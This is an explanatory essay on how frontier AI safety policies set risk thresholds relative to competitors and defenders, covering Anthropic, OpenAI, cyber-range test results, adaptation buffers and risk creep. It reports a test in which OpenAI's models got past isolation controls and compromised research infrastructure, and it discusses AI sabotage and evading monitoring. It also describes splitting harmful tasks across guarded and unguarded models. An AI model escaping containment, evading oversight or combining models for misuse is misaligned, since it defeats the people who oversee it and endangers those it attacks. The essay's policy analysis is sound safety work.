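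Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in February 2026, made other developers' behaviour central. Anthropic argued that the total risk from AI depends on many companies, so a promise about one company's models doesn't control it. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic added that the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and promote the public benefit. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The July 2026 version repeats this passage.

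Anthropic gave further reasons when it announced version 3.0. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its test results were often too ambiguous to make a strong public case. Government action on safety had been slow, and politicians had become more interested in competitiveness and growth. One company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards that the old policy envisaged for later models alone. Anthropic cited a report on protecting model weights by RAND, a research organisation. RAND described its highest security standard, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

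These reasons support a policy that separates what one company can promise from what would be enough, but not all of them support comparison with rivals. A safeguard that nobody can build is a problem even for a developer with no competitors, and ambiguous tests make any kind of threshold harder to use.

#### Company plans and industry recommendations

In version 3.0, Anthropic listed its own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. The two lists differ more for some thresholds than for others.

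At the threshold for known biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's own plans nearly match its recommendation for the industry, which it expects its ASL-3 safeguards to meet. The gap is larger for novel weapons. Anthropic plans to apply protections of ASL-3 strength to a wider range of uses and to develop policy proposals for detecting and responding to such threats. For the industry, it recommends protections that even well-funded expert teams could not reliably get around, probably including security close to the second-highest of RAND's five levels.

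The gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it promises is largest for automated AI research. It recommends that a developer make a strong argument that neither users backed by leading states nor the developer's own chief executive could use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan consists mostly of projects, such as ambitious security research and keeping comprehensive records of its AI development. It expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but makes no guarantee about the safety of such advanced AI. Its promises therefore fall further short of what it considers adequate as models become more capable. Anthropic says it will discuss these gaps publicly in its Risk Reports, which it has to publish every three to six months.

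#### Relying on a marginal-risk argument

A Risk Report must always analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. If Anthropic finds that the risk from systems like its own is high across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that it adds little to that risk, it must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. In that case it must explain the benefits of continuing and report what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

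Anthropic defines a marginal-risk analysis as an argument that takes into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Read strictly, the word "unavoidably" would limit which risks Anthropic could use to justify going ahead. It could cite a competitor's published weights, which nobody can recall, but not a competitor's plan to release a model next year, which regulators or an agreement between companies could still change.

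Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, normally approve a Risk Report themselves. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on policy changes. If marginal-risk analysis plays "a major role" in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must approve the report. This gives the Trust more power than it had under the 2024 footnote, because the rule that footnote was attached to required the board's approval for policy changes but only consultation with the Trust. In April 2026, Anthropic also allowed the Trust to request an external review of a Risk Report.

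Version 3.0 requires the extra analysis when an argument "partly" justifies the decision, but requires the extra approval only when the argument plays a "major" role. It gives no test for telling the two conditions apart, which leaves some room for interpretation.

#### The three competitor scenarios

An appendix to version 3.0 sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which in that version meant models that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate AI research.

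| Scenario | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What Anthropic will do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has such a model or soon will, and no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safeguards | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
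| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is a significant improvement, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost or effort | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it, without necessarily delaying |

The table has no row for the case that worries Anthropic most, in which it is not clearly ahead and at least one serious competitor lacks strong safeguards. The appendix doesn't commit Anthropic to a delay in that case. Neither commitment to delay takes effect automatically when the evidence is unclear, because the first scenario requires "clear evidence" and the second requires "strong evidence" about all relevant competitors. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies and will have to use its judgement.

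### Did Anthropic abandon its pledge to pause?

The main criticism of version 3.0 was that Anthropic had given up a promise to stop when it couldn't make a model safe. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, called its February 2026 article *The end of voluntary pauses*, and Semafor reported that Anthropic had eased its restrictions to avoid slowing development. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Anthropic promised in the first version to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The promise remained through version 2.2.

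Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards and Anthropic couldn't provide them or an adequate substitute, it had to withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete its weights. It also had to pause the training of any model at least as capable until the required security was in place. Anthropic thought it would rarely need to take the strongest of these steps.

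In its defence, Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure and defined the safeguards for future models loosely enough to comply easily, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose. It chose instead to admit the problem and change the rules before its models reached the higher levels. In April 2026, after readers commented on version 3.0, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it considers this appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it.

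That clarification confirms that version 3.0 allows a pause, but it doesn't answer the criticism. Any company can choose to stop developing a product, and the old promise was valuable because it required Anthropic to stop under stated conditions.

Anthropic can fairly reply that the promise had been conditional since 2024, because the footnote allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor behaved recklessly. But version 3.0 also loosened parts of the policy regardless of what competitors do. In May 2025, Anthropic expected its higher threshold for biological and other weapons to require new safeguards beyond ASL-3. For the nearest equivalent in version 3.0, it plans protections "at least as strong as" ASL-3. By Anthropic's own account, the situation that justified the change had not yet arisen, and the old footnote would have allowed the same relaxation once it did.

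### Why take other developers into account at all?

The case for comparison rests on two claims, one about safeguards and the other about pausing. It doesn't depend on whether Anthropic handled its revision well.

The first argument is that a safeguard's drawbacks are justified only if it changes what happens. In the invented example earlier, other developers' models had already raised the yearly chance of a successful attack to 3%, and one more model raised it to 3.1%. Perfect safeguards on that model could remove only the last 0.1 percentage points, but their drawbacks would be as great as if it were the only dangerous model in the world. Kapoor and colleagues describe one such drawback. Researchers who simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech, need models without safety filters, and most closed models would suppress the outputs they study.

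A simple model shows why the least careful developer can matter so much. Suppose that attackers can choose freely among $n$ models and always pick the one that helps them most. If $r_i$ is the chance that an attack succeeds with developer $i$'s model, the overall risk is

$$R = \max(r_1, r_2, \ldots, r_n)$$

If one developer's model gives attackers a 3% chance of success and another's gives them 1%, the overall risk stays at 3% even if the second developer halves its figure. The second developer would do better to spend its money on almost any other way of reducing the danger, such as helping the first developer improve its safeguards.

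But the same formula also implies a collective action problem if every developer reasons like this. Suppose two developers are at 3% and the rest are at 1%. Neither of the two can reduce the overall risk alone, because attackers would switch to the other. If each therefore decides against stronger safeguards, the risk stays at 3%, even though the two could reduce it to 1% by acting together. Developers can help solve this problem by each promising to adopt strong safeguards if the others do too. Anthropic's second competitor scenario is roughly this kind of conditional promise.

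The model makes the case for relaxing safeguards look stronger than it is, because real attackers don't always choose the best tool. Some use whatever product they already have, and others can't run a large open-weight model. Small differences between models can also add up, which a single comparison would not show.

The second claim is that a policy that always requires the most careful company to stop could make the world more dangerous. Suppose that company is slightly ahead and pauses for a year because it can't meet its own standard. If its rivals continue, a less careful company reaches the same capabilities a few months later and takes the lead. The paused company then has less money, less influence on regulation, and no access to the latest models for its safety research.

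How convincing this argument is depends on facts that are hard to know. If rivals are far behind, a pause gains a lot of time. Anthropic accepts this in its first competitor scenario, where it promises to delay only while it has a significant lead. A pause might also persuade governments or rivals to take the danger seriously, and then the paused company would not be acting alone for long. If rivals are working fast mainly to catch up with the leader, the leader's decision to continue helps keep the pace high.

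Any developer that believes it is more careful than its competitors can also make this argument, and most developers probably believe this about themselves. If each of them continues so that the others don't get ahead, none of them pauses, including those that are wrong about being more careful. This is a good reason to require outside approval when a company makes the argument about itself. Even so, a company with doubtful motives could be right that stopping alone would do no good.

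### What happens as rival systems improve

A relative threshold rises with the capability of the best system that attackers can freely use. A model that would have been above the threshold in January can be below it in June, although its abilities haven't changed, because another company has released something equally capable. The effect of the other system depends on how well it is guarded as well as how capable it is. A highly capable model that only a hundred vetted laboratories can use adds little to what an attacker can do, so it should raise the threshold less than a mediocre model that anyone can download.

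It also matters whether the change is reversible. A competitor that runs its model on its own servers with poor filters can improve the filters later. The risk without the new model then falls, and the reason for weaker safeguards disappears. A consistent framework would then require the developer to strengthen its safeguards again. OpenAI's clause describes when OpenAI may lower its requirements but has no provision for restoring them.

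An open-weight release permanently raises the baseline in any framework that counts open-weight models, because the help the model provides stays available. After that, only better defences could reduce the danger. One careless release can therefore weaken the safeguards that a relative framework requires for every later model at or below that level of capability, including models from companies that opposed the release.

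Competitor clauses can also make safeguards stronger. Anthropic's second scenario would require it to delay its most advanced models until it matched careful competitors. The third scenario requires a serious effort to adopt a better safeguard that even one competitor has shown to be affordable. A developer that discovers an affordable and more effective filter therefore raises the standard for Anthropic too, even if no other developer adopts it.

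Some evidence suggests that developers voluntarily copy one another's safety measures. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that some companies later introduced filters for biological weapons resembling its own. Anthropic has an interest in presenting its policy as influential, and companies facing the same danger might have found similar solutions anyway. But OpenAI confirms at least one connection, noting that its practice of writing separate reports on a model's capabilities and its safeguards parallels Anthropic's updated policy.

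A clause that permits weaker safeguards depends on what the most careless competitor does, while a clause like Anthropic's third scenario depends on the most careful one. Both can apply at the same time. A developer could have good reason to adopt one company's better filter in the same month that another company's open-weight release makes part of the developer's own security unnecessary.

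## The case for comparison with defenders

A developer can study rival models to estimate how much help attackers already have, but whether an attack would succeed also depends on the target. A model that can break into badly maintained office networks is dangerous while there are many such networks, and would be much less dangerous if their owners fixed them. A defender-indexed threshold depends on how well the targets, institutions or overseers facing a model can resist it.

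### Thresholds that depend on defences

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two thresholds for cybersecurity, and both describe the target as well as the model.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove the bottlenecks that limit cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Strong security, and safeguards against misuse before outside release |
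| Critical | Find and exploit zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, so no fix exists. Hardening a system means making it more difficult to attack, for instance by closing unneeded connections and limiting what each account can do.

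OpenAI doesn't define "hardened" alongside these thresholds, and the word has at least two reasonable readings. It could refer to the security standards of the day, which would make the baseline move, or to the standards in force when OpenAI wrote the framework, which would keep it fixed. Suppose a model can break into networks that follow the best security practice of 2025, but fails against the better practice of 2027. The model is above the threshold in 2025 under both readings, but it stays above the threshold in 2027 only if the baseline is fixed.

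OpenAI's own paraphrases don't settle this. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025) described a High model as one that could develop working zero-day exploits against "well-defended systems", which sounds like a harder target than a "reasonably hardened" one. But it also included models that "meaningfully assist with" complex, stealthy intrusions. That partly answers the complaint in the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that models might give human hackers an enormous boost well before they automated anything.

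OpenAI also gives a defence-related reason for its High threshold, worrying that a model at that level "may upset the current cyberoffense-cyberdefense balance" by making existing attacks easy to repeat. It counts itself among the possible targets, since a model able to get past OpenAI's monitoring could make every other danger harder to track. One expected response to a High model is to contribute to better cyberdefence tools and policies.

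Defences matter even earlier, when OpenAI decides which dangers need a threshold. It tracks a danger only if the harm would be immediate or if nobody could feasibly remedy it. OpenAI could therefore stop tracking a slow-acting harm if someone found a feasible remedy.

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Of its thresholds, the one for sabotage by an AI system depends most on conditions outside the system. Anthropic introduced it in February 2026 as "High-stakes sabotage opportunities" and had renamed it "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" by July. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity to pursue goals autonomously and deceptively. A system crosses the threshold if it could plausibly commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

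Reliance and access are facts about how people use a model, and Anthropic labels its list "Capability or usage threshold". So a company could cross this threshold with a model it has had for a year, by connecting the model to more systems or letting it do more of the staff's work. It could go back below the threshold by removing the access. Such changes would not move a model across a threshold for whether it can help a novice make a pathogen.

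Human oversight affects whether a system meets this threshold, because Anthropic treats irreversible sabotage as sabotage that would generally go unnoticed. A system is less likely to meet it if people review its work closely enough to catch and undo serious damage. Anthropic expects the problem to arise first inside AI companies, where models help to train and assess their successors, and perhaps later in governments.

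Anthropic's standard for protecting model weights treats the developer as the defender and depends on who the attackers are. Anthropic recommends that any developer in the industry whose models can automate AI research be able to withstand "the strongest plausible threat actors" that aren't bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Companies bound by such a regime wouldn't have to treat each other as potential thieves. An international agreement could therefore lower the necessary level of security without any change to a model, while thieves with better hacking tools could raise it.

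### The same ability against different defences

The expected harm from one kind of attack depends on every target that attackers might try:

$$R = \sum_i a_i \, s(c, d_i) \, h_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the number of attacks on target $i$, $h_i$ is the harm if one succeeds, and $s(c, d_i)$ is the chance of success when attackers with capability $c$ face defences $d_i$. A fixed capability threshold concerns only $c$, but people can also reduce $R$ by strengthening defences.

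In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues make the general argument for adaptation, which they define as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability that has spread to a given extent. Society can discourage people from harmful uses, stop those uses from doing damage, or limit the damage afterwards. For a cyberattack on a hospital, these might be effective policing, patched software, and backups that let the hospital restore its records the same day. They think adaptation is increasingly necessary because restricting AI becomes less feasible as more developers can build advanced systems, and because restrictions block useful applications along with harmful ones. They present adaptation as a complement to restrictions.

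Google DeepMind applied similar reasoning to its own thresholds in 2025, saying it expected them to evolve as infrastructure adapts. A level of hacking ability that could black out a city today might be harmless once the grid's operators have replaced their most vulnerable equipment. A threshold meant to mark the point at which severe harm becomes likely should then go up.

Better defences are a sounder reason to raise a threshold than a rival's release, because they reduce the total danger. A rival's release makes the developer's own contribution to that danger smaller without making anyone safer.

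Another argument is that defenders benefit from the same abilities as attackers. A model that finds flaws in software is useful both to a thief and to the company that wrote the software. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) makes this point about finding vulnerabilities, repairing them automatically and responding faster to attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used several frontier models to look for flaws in its own computer systems and reported that every model found something worth patching. Under a fixed threshold, this ability counts only as a danger, while an evaluator who considers defenders can also count as a benefit the flaws that defenders find first.

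This argument is easy to overstate, because a defender benefits only if someone acts on what the model finds, and an attacker may need just one flaw that nobody has fixed.

### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, and has tested how far models get when attacking them without human help. Its 2026 results cover networks with very different defences.

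| Reported in 2026 | Network | Defences | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | No active defenders or defensive tools | Claude Mythos Preview | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts |
| May | The Last Ones | Same | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Same | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | No active defences | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
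| December | Zero Energy | Stronger security controls and automated protection on individual machines, but no active defenders | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |
| December | Zero Energy | Same | GPT-5.6 Sol | No attempt |

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a corporate network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It completed 22 on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It could use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and its performance was still improving as it approached that limit.

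Nobody was defending the network, though, and the test didn't penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The May gains reported in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* came from a newer version of Mythos Preview and from GPT-5.5, and they have the same limitation. The newer version also became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, which includes the kind of technology that runs industrial equipment.

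The December test was much closer to what OpenAI means by a hardened target. AISI built Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The older network, The Last Ones, contains vulnerabilities that form a planned route through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has no deliberately planted route, so the models had to find their own. Their objective was to gain administrative control of the part of the network that held the fictional company's research, and they received no instructions on how to do it.

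GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Ordinary criminals could afford an attack at those prices, provided they could get a model this capable without its safeguards. AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards, so the public versions would probably have refused much of the work.

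Zero Energy was also easier to attack than a well-run company's network. It had no security team watching for intruders and no person or AI system to respond to them. AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections because they didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration mistake let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the machines exposed to the outside. The network was also small and had none of the cloud services that most organisations now depend on.

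Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or could evade a capable security team. But he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. So the test probably overstates the danger to an organisation with a good security team, but it may well understate the danger to one with no security team and years of neglected updates.

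A range also fixes a comparison with defenders to the defences of a particular date. The machines in Zero Energy have the security updates that were available before September 2026. If AISI keeps them that way, testing a 2028 model on the same network will show whether it can beat the defences of 2026, but AISI will have to build another range to find out whether it can beat those of 2028.

### Adaptation buffers

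Defences take time to build, so it matters how long attackers have to wait for a new ability. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls this interval an adaptation buffer. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that once a leading company's model has a dangerous ability, others will eventually be able to reproduce it cheaply. She thinks that trying to prevent this forever is unrealistic and could require very intrusive controls, and that it's more useful to use the time before the ability becomes widespread to prepare.

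AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimated this interval for cybersecurity. It compared two leading open-weight models with earlier closed ones and found that the open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind. For most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

The two ends of the new range come from different tests. On 70 short tasks in skills such as finding software flaws, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On The Last Ones, a network simulation that requires a long series of actions, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse than GLM-5.2 in the simulation. So a hacker who wants help with individual steps may have a shorter wait than one who wants a model to carry out the whole attack. AISI considers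 the simulation evidence weaker because it comes from few networks.

#### A worked example

Suppose a company releases a closed model that can find and exploit flaws in widely used equipment. Let $T$ be the number of months that the equipment's operators need to fix it, and $L$ the number of months until an open-weight model can do the same thing. Then

$$\text{months of exposure} = \max(0,\ T - L)$$

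If the operators need 3 months, they finish between 1 and 4 months before an open-weight equivalent appears. If they need 12 months, they remain exposed for 5 to 8 months after it appears. If they need 6 months, they would have finished in time with the longer gap of 2025, but could now be exposed for up to 2 months.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The operators start work on the day the closed model comes out and already know what to fix.
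- The closed model's safeguards work, and nobody steals its weights, so attackers can't use it in the meantime.
- Open-weight models keep following at the same distance. AISI warns that its findings don't predict whether they will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.
- Models with similar scores in AISI's tests are about equally dangerous to real equipment.
- Once the operators have fixed the equipment, it stays secure against the next model as well.

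The last assumption is the most doubtful. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that leading models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length would grow almost sixfold during a 12-month repair programme. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend. If operators take a year to fix the flaws one model finds, two or three stronger models could come out in that time.

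Some evidence suggests that the gap persisted after the jumps in April. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026 and planned to make open-weight. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it significantly below the latest frontier models. However, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it was better than GLM-5.2 and helped with offensive work without refusing.

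OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If the gap AISI measured in July also applied to Astra, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between January and April 2027. AISI's decision to test Astra without safeguards would then look realistic, because people who download an open-weight model can usually remove its refusals.

#### What the buffer requires of the developer

An adaptation buffer exists only if the developer of the first capable model keeps attackers from using that model. If the developer releases it without effective safeguards, $L$ is zero and the operators are exposed for the full $T$ months. A company can't consistently argue both that society will have time to adapt and that its safeguards are unnecessary, because the safeguards provide that time.

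Comparison with defenders therefore supports strict safeguards when a dangerous ability first appears, followed by a review once people have strengthened the relevant defences. The timing of the review should depend on how much of that work they have finished. In the example, a company that relaxed its filters after six months would do so too early for any operator who needs twelve.

### Early access for defenders

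A developer can lengthen the buffer by letting defenders use a model before everyone else. If defenders receive it two months before general release, operators who need 12 months are exposed for 3 to 6 months instead of 5 to 8. Early access may also make the first assumption in the example more realistic for operators who don't know what is wrong with their equipment.

OpenAI announced a programme of this kind in December 2025, which would give approved defenders access to more of its models' abilities than ordinary customers get. Scores on hacking challenges had risen from 27% with GPT-5 in August to 76% with another model in November, and OpenAI had begun planning as though every new model might reach the High threshold. It also offered to scan some non-commercial open-source software for free with Aardvark, an AI agent that looks for flaws and proposes fixes.

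Anthropic's counterpart is Project Glasswing. *The Defenders Window*, by the security consultancy LRQA, describes the two companies' programmes as part of a shift towards tiered access, in which an organisation's defences depend partly on which tier of AI it can use.

The results that OpenAI has reported so far are mostly counts of flaws. In late 2026 it gave a small group of vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit vulnerabilities. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* lists what the company said it had found:

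- 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, rated as high severity. Mozilla has begun releasing fixes.
- Working exploits for 948 flaws in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown.
- 304 critical Linux findings that OpenAI has disclosed to the people who maintain the software, along with proposed patches.

These numbers are substantial, and fixes to shared software can protect people who have never heard of the programme. But the figures are OpenAI's own, and they count discoveries. Measuring how much safer people are would require knowing how many machines have received the fixes and whether attackers would otherwise have found the same flaws. Firefox usually updates itself, so its users should benefit quickly. Linux also runs on routers, industrial controllers and other equipment whose manufacturers may not provide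 updates and whose owners may take years to install them.

Early access also carries a risk, because each additional customer is another organisation where someone could steal a password or misuse the model. This is a reason to keep the first group small, but a small group will tend to be made up of companies that already have good security.

### Uneven, slow and missing defences

A threshold that refers to hardened targets can miss a model that is dangerous to everyone else. Imagine 100 organisations that attackers try once each, with the same harm from every success. Half are well defended, and attacks on them succeed 2% of the time. The other half are poorly defended, and attacks succeed 40% of the time. The expected number of successful attacks is

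$$50 \times 0.02 + 50 \times 0.4 = 21$$

and the poorly defended half accounts for 20 of them. If the well-defended organisations improve until only 1% of attacks on them succeed, the total falls to 20.5. If half of the poorly defended ones merely catch up with the 2% rate, it falls to 11.5. An evaluator who tested the model only against the well-defended group would see a nearly harmless system in every case.

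OpenAI's High threshold partly avoids this problem because a model also qualifies if it can automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities, whether or not the target is hardened. Its Critical threshold covers only hardened targets. That's reasonable for a level meant to identify entirely new dangers, but a model well below it could still shut down many clinics and town councils.

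Those organisations are often weak for reasons that better AI won't fix. OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", in which AI may give defenders a temporary advantage. Yet OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also lists problems that have persisted for decades, including insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance. After the Zero Energy result, Haigh advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days" and to take old systems offline if they can't monitor or patch them. He acknowledged that none of this advice was new. If many organisations have ignored it for years, an evaluator shouldn't assume they will follow it in the next few months.

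Biology is a worse fit for this kind of threshold. A software company can copy a finished patch to millions of machines at almost no cost, but a new vaccine needs trials and manufacturing, and health workers then have to give it to people one at a time. In the COVID-19 pandemic, regulators authorised the first widely used vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was very fast by historical standards. In its Critical threshold for biology, OpenAI notes "few available societal safeguards" against a new agent of the most dangerous kind.

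The open-weight lag can't be assumed to be the same in biology either, since AISI measured only cyber capabilities and says its results support no conclusions about others. Even if it were the same, 4 to 7 months would be far too short to prepare for an unfamiliar pathogen. Better air filtration, disease surveillance and screening of DNA orders could work against many pathogens at once, and governments could begin on them now. Until these measures are in place, a fixed threshold is safer for biological weapons, because a threshold based on expected improvements would rise before the protection existed.

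A developer can make the same mistake with software by counting defences that nobody has deployed. "A patch is available" may mean that a programmer has written one, that the manufacturer has released it, or that most users have installed it. Only widespread installation stops many attacks. The developer also has a commercial reason to be optimistic, especially if it sells the tools meant to improve the defences.

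Defences can also turn out to be weaker than the people who installed them thought. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The controls failed even though OpenAI knew more about those models than any hospital or electricity company could.

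A developer that wants to relax its safeguards because defences have improved should therefore have to show how many of the exposed systems have the new protection, and that the protection withstands attacks using its model. It should count the systems that would cause the most harm if they failed, including the badly maintained ones. For equipment that operators can't update, it should assume no improvement until they have replaced it or disconnected it from the internet.

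## Whether small additions to risk add up

A developer that counts only what its own model adds to existing risk can report a small number every time while the total risk keeps growing. In a hypothetical example, the chance of a catastrophic attack somewhere in the world starts at 1% a year. Ten models come out one after another, and each raises the chance by 0.4 percentage points, so it is 5% after the tenth release.

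If each release can add as much as 0.5 points of risk over existing systems, all ten pass. If total risk can instead never rise more than 2 points above its starting level, the first five releases use up the whole allowance. The rule then blocks the sixth, and risk stays at 3%.

The same fixed rule works badly in another hypothetical case. A rival has released an unguarded system that raised the risk from 1% to 5%. A second developer has an equally capable model that would raise it to 5.1%, an increase of 0.1 points over existing systems. Measured from the starting world, though, the risk after this release would be 4.1 points higher. The second developer must therefore hold its model back because of risk that the rival added, even though doing so makes the world hardly any safer.

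With a limit of $d$ points per release and a starting risk of $R_0$, the risk after $n$ releases can be as high as

$$R_n = R_0 + nd$$

which keeps growing as long as developers keep releasing models. A limit of $D$ points above the starting world holds the risk at $R_0 + D$ or below, however many models come out.

Few developers apply a fixed limit in quite this form. OpenAI and Google DeepMind compare each model by itself with a world without modern AI. If each model were a more capable successor to the last, this test would stop the sixth release, because that model alone would raise the risk from 1% to 3.4%. But if the ten models were separate products with separate users, and each added 0.4 points regardless of what else was on the market, every model would pass a 2-point test and the total risk would still reach 5%. A fixed capability threshold therefore protects against risk that accumulates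 as models become more capable, but not against risk that accumulates as the number of models grows.

### Risk creep

The Frontier Model Forum calls this kind of accumulation "risk creep". In its June 2025 report, it warned that several models could together produce a large increase in risk even if none of them crossed a threshold by itself. But the Forum also saw problems with a fixed standard, and left open whether to use one. A fixed standard could put a developer at a disadvantage to less careful competitors, and would be hard to maintain without industry-wide or international standards. Threats also change over time, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI.

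Alaga and Chen took a firmer view in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, warning that if developers shift towards baselines that include existing AI, each model may appear incrementally safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. This can happen without dishonesty or error. In the invented example, every reported addition of 0.4 points is accurate.

A developer can produce this effect without competitors. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it "a slippery slope" to judge a new open-weight model by how much risk it adds over the same company's previous model. The paper also says that using existing models as the baseline could easily make risk grow exponentially as the number of releases rises each year.

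Whether the growth is exponential depends partly on how the developer states its limit. A limit of 0.5 points per release allows steady growth. If the limit were 10% of the current risk, each release could add more than the last, and the risk could double about every seven releases. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives a separate reason to state increases in absolute terms: a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

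Developers can also pass a per-release test by taking smaller steps. A model that adds 4 points exceeds a 0.5-point limit, but ten successive versions that each add 0.4 points all pass and add the same total. An annual limit would close this loophole, but ten developers with an allowance of 0.5 points each could still add 5 points a year between them.

### When weaker safeguards make no difference

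Competitor clauses rest on the idea that a developer can sometimes relax its safeguards without making the world more dangerous. Williams and colleagues think marginal risk is a sensible measure in general, but they identified three conditions that would have to hold for the total risk of misuse to stay level when developers use it this way.

- Attackers know about the rival's model. Williams and colleagues find this questionable, because information about a model's dangerous abilities may not be public. An attacker might use a famous product without realising that a more obscure one would help more.
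- Attackers can switch to the rival's model easily. This is also questionable. Switching is probably cheap in most cases, but not always for someone moving from a closed model to an open-weight one.
- Attackers gain nothing by using the two models together. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely to be true, since different models have different strengths.

This example, again with invented numbers, shows the effect of the first two conditions. Five equally capable models each attract 100 would-be attackers. Four of the developers have filters that stop 95% of them, while the fifth developer's filters stop only 50%. The four careful developers then weaken their filters until they stop only 51%, just above the fifth developer's rate. The table shows how many attackers get the help they want, depending on how many of the careful developers' attackers know about the fifth model and move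 to it.

| Attackers who switch to the laxest model | Get help before the change | Get help after it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 246 |
| Half | 160 | 248 |
| All | 250 | 250 |

Relaxing the careful developers' filters does no harm if every attacker the filters block switches to the rival's model, because the filters were then achieving nothing. If none switch, relaxing the filters makes successful misuse three and a half times as common, and even if half switch, it rises by more than 50%. A developer that relies on a competitor clause therefore needs to know how attackers behave as well as how capable the rival's model is.

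### Using two models together

The evidence on the third condition comes from experiments by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. They noticed that many harmful tasks consist of a difficult part that looks harmless and an easy part that is plainly malicious. A highly capable model with good safeguards will do the difficult part, and a weaker model without such safeguards will do the easy part.

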